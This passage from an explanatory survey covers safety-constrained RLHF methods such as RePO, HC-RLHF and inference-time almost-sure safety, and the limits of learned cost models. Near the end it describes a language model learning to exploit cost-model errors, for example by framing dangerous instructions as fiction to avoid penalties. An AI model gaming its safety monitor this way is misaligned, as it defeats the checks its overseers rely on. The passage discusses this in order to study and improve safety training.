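$$\frac{\text{reward objective}-\lambda\times\text{cost objective}}{1+\lambda}$$

At λ = 1, reward and cost have equal weight, and at λ = 9, cost has 90% of the weight. Safe replies never receive a penalty, so the model gains nothing by making them more cautious.

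In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half its replies were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost didn't make the model safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe replies. The researchers claim safety for nearly all prompts rather than for every possible reply, since training samples only some replies.

### Limits with high confidence or probability one

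Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the limit on average cost but add a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a deliberately strict limit. It then calculates an upper bound on the average cost from m replies to the reserved prompts:

$$\bar C+\frac{S}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta}$$

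where C̄ is the average cost of those replies, S is their standard deviation, and t is a number from Student's t-distribution that depends on the permitted error probability δ. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model.

With δ = 0.1, an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 4, 100 replies give an upper bound of −0.5 + 0.4 × 1.29 = 0.016. The model therefore fails a limit of zero, although its measured average is below zero. With 400 replies, the bound falls to about −0.24 and the model passes.

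The 90% confidence applies to the whole procedure, so at most 10% of runs should return a model that breaks the limit. It doesn't mean that 90% of replies are safe, and harmless replies can still offset harmful ones. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken if people rephrase requests to avoid detection.

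In 30 runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. Thirty runs without a violation rule out failure rates above about 10%, which is just enough to support the promised maximum of δ. But every candidate model passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test rejects unsafe models. In a separate experiment with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

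HC-RLHF also trains its cost model without the safe-or-unsafe labels, using only rankings. Adding the same number to every cost leaves the ranking loss unchanged, so the loss can't distinguish costs of 3 and 2 from costs of −2 and −3, and nothing in it makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. The statistical guarantee may therefore hold for a limit of zero even if that limit doesn't separate safe replies from unsafe ones.

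*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims to enforce a cost limit with probability 1. It adapts the remaining-budget method of Sootla and colleagues to text generation, and uses a learned critic to guide the choice of text without retraining the language model. The safety proof covers only the cost that the method tracks, so a harmful reply with a low learned cost can still satisfy the limit.

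Many other methods limit the average cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes this as a relaxation that makes the problem feasible. Its method is intended to avoid the memory demands of training separate reward, cost and language models. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the constrained Markov decision process to models that accept images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. It also describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the distribution of costs instead of only their average.

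| Work | What the limit covers | How the method enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Average learned cost | Adjustable multiplier |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Average learned cost | Strict training limit, then a test on reserved prompts |
| Peng and colleagues | Learned cost of every reply | Growing penalty on unsafe replies |
| *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* | Learned cost, with probability 1 | Remaining budget in the state |

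### When the violation label is wrong

All these limits apply to a learned judgement of harm. A contact sensor measures a physical event, but the difference between robots and language models is one of degree, because robots can use learned judgements too. On the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a neural network to detect collisions from sensor readings and joint positions. Researchers can check that network by looking at the arm, but people often disagree about whether a language model's reply is harmful. In the Safe RLHF study, annotators agreed on safety only 66.53% of the time.

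The cost models in that study classified 95.62% of test replies correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. Such errors matter more as harmful replies become rarer. Suppose a cost model correctly classifies about 86% of both harmful and harmless replies, and 245 of 10,000 replies are harmful, the final model's rate of 2.45%. It would flag about 211 harmful replies and 1,366 harmless ones, so only 13% of flagged replies would be harmful. Training against these flags would mostly penalize harmless replies and would miss 34 harmful ones.

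Banerjee (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argues that cost models often react to superficial keywords instead of meaning. Such a model might penalise a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Banerjee also reports that the rankings can outweigh the safety labels, so that replies labelled safe receive positive costs. Banerjee proposes training the cost model on carefully selected data and replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty. Banerjee claims that this guarantees the constraint, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the cost model's scores are.

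A policy can also learn to exploit these errors during training. If the cost model assigns a low cost to dangerous instructions presented as fiction, such replies can still earn a high reward, and the language model learns to produce more of them. A robot could similarly learn to make contacts that its sensor misses. But a language model can rephrase a reply in far more ways than a robot arm can touch an obstacle undetected, and users can also search for what the cost model misses.

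Evaluations that reuse the training models can't detect this problem. Chittepu and colleagues classified 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's replies as safe using their own cost model. They also had GPT-4 compare the harmlessness of HC-RLHF's and Safe RLHF's replies to 100 new prompts. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's reply less harmful on 46 prompts, Safe RLHF's on 29 and neither on 25. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The crowdworkers' figure of 2.45% for Safe RLHF is stronger evidence of a real reduction in harm, because people judged the replies directly.
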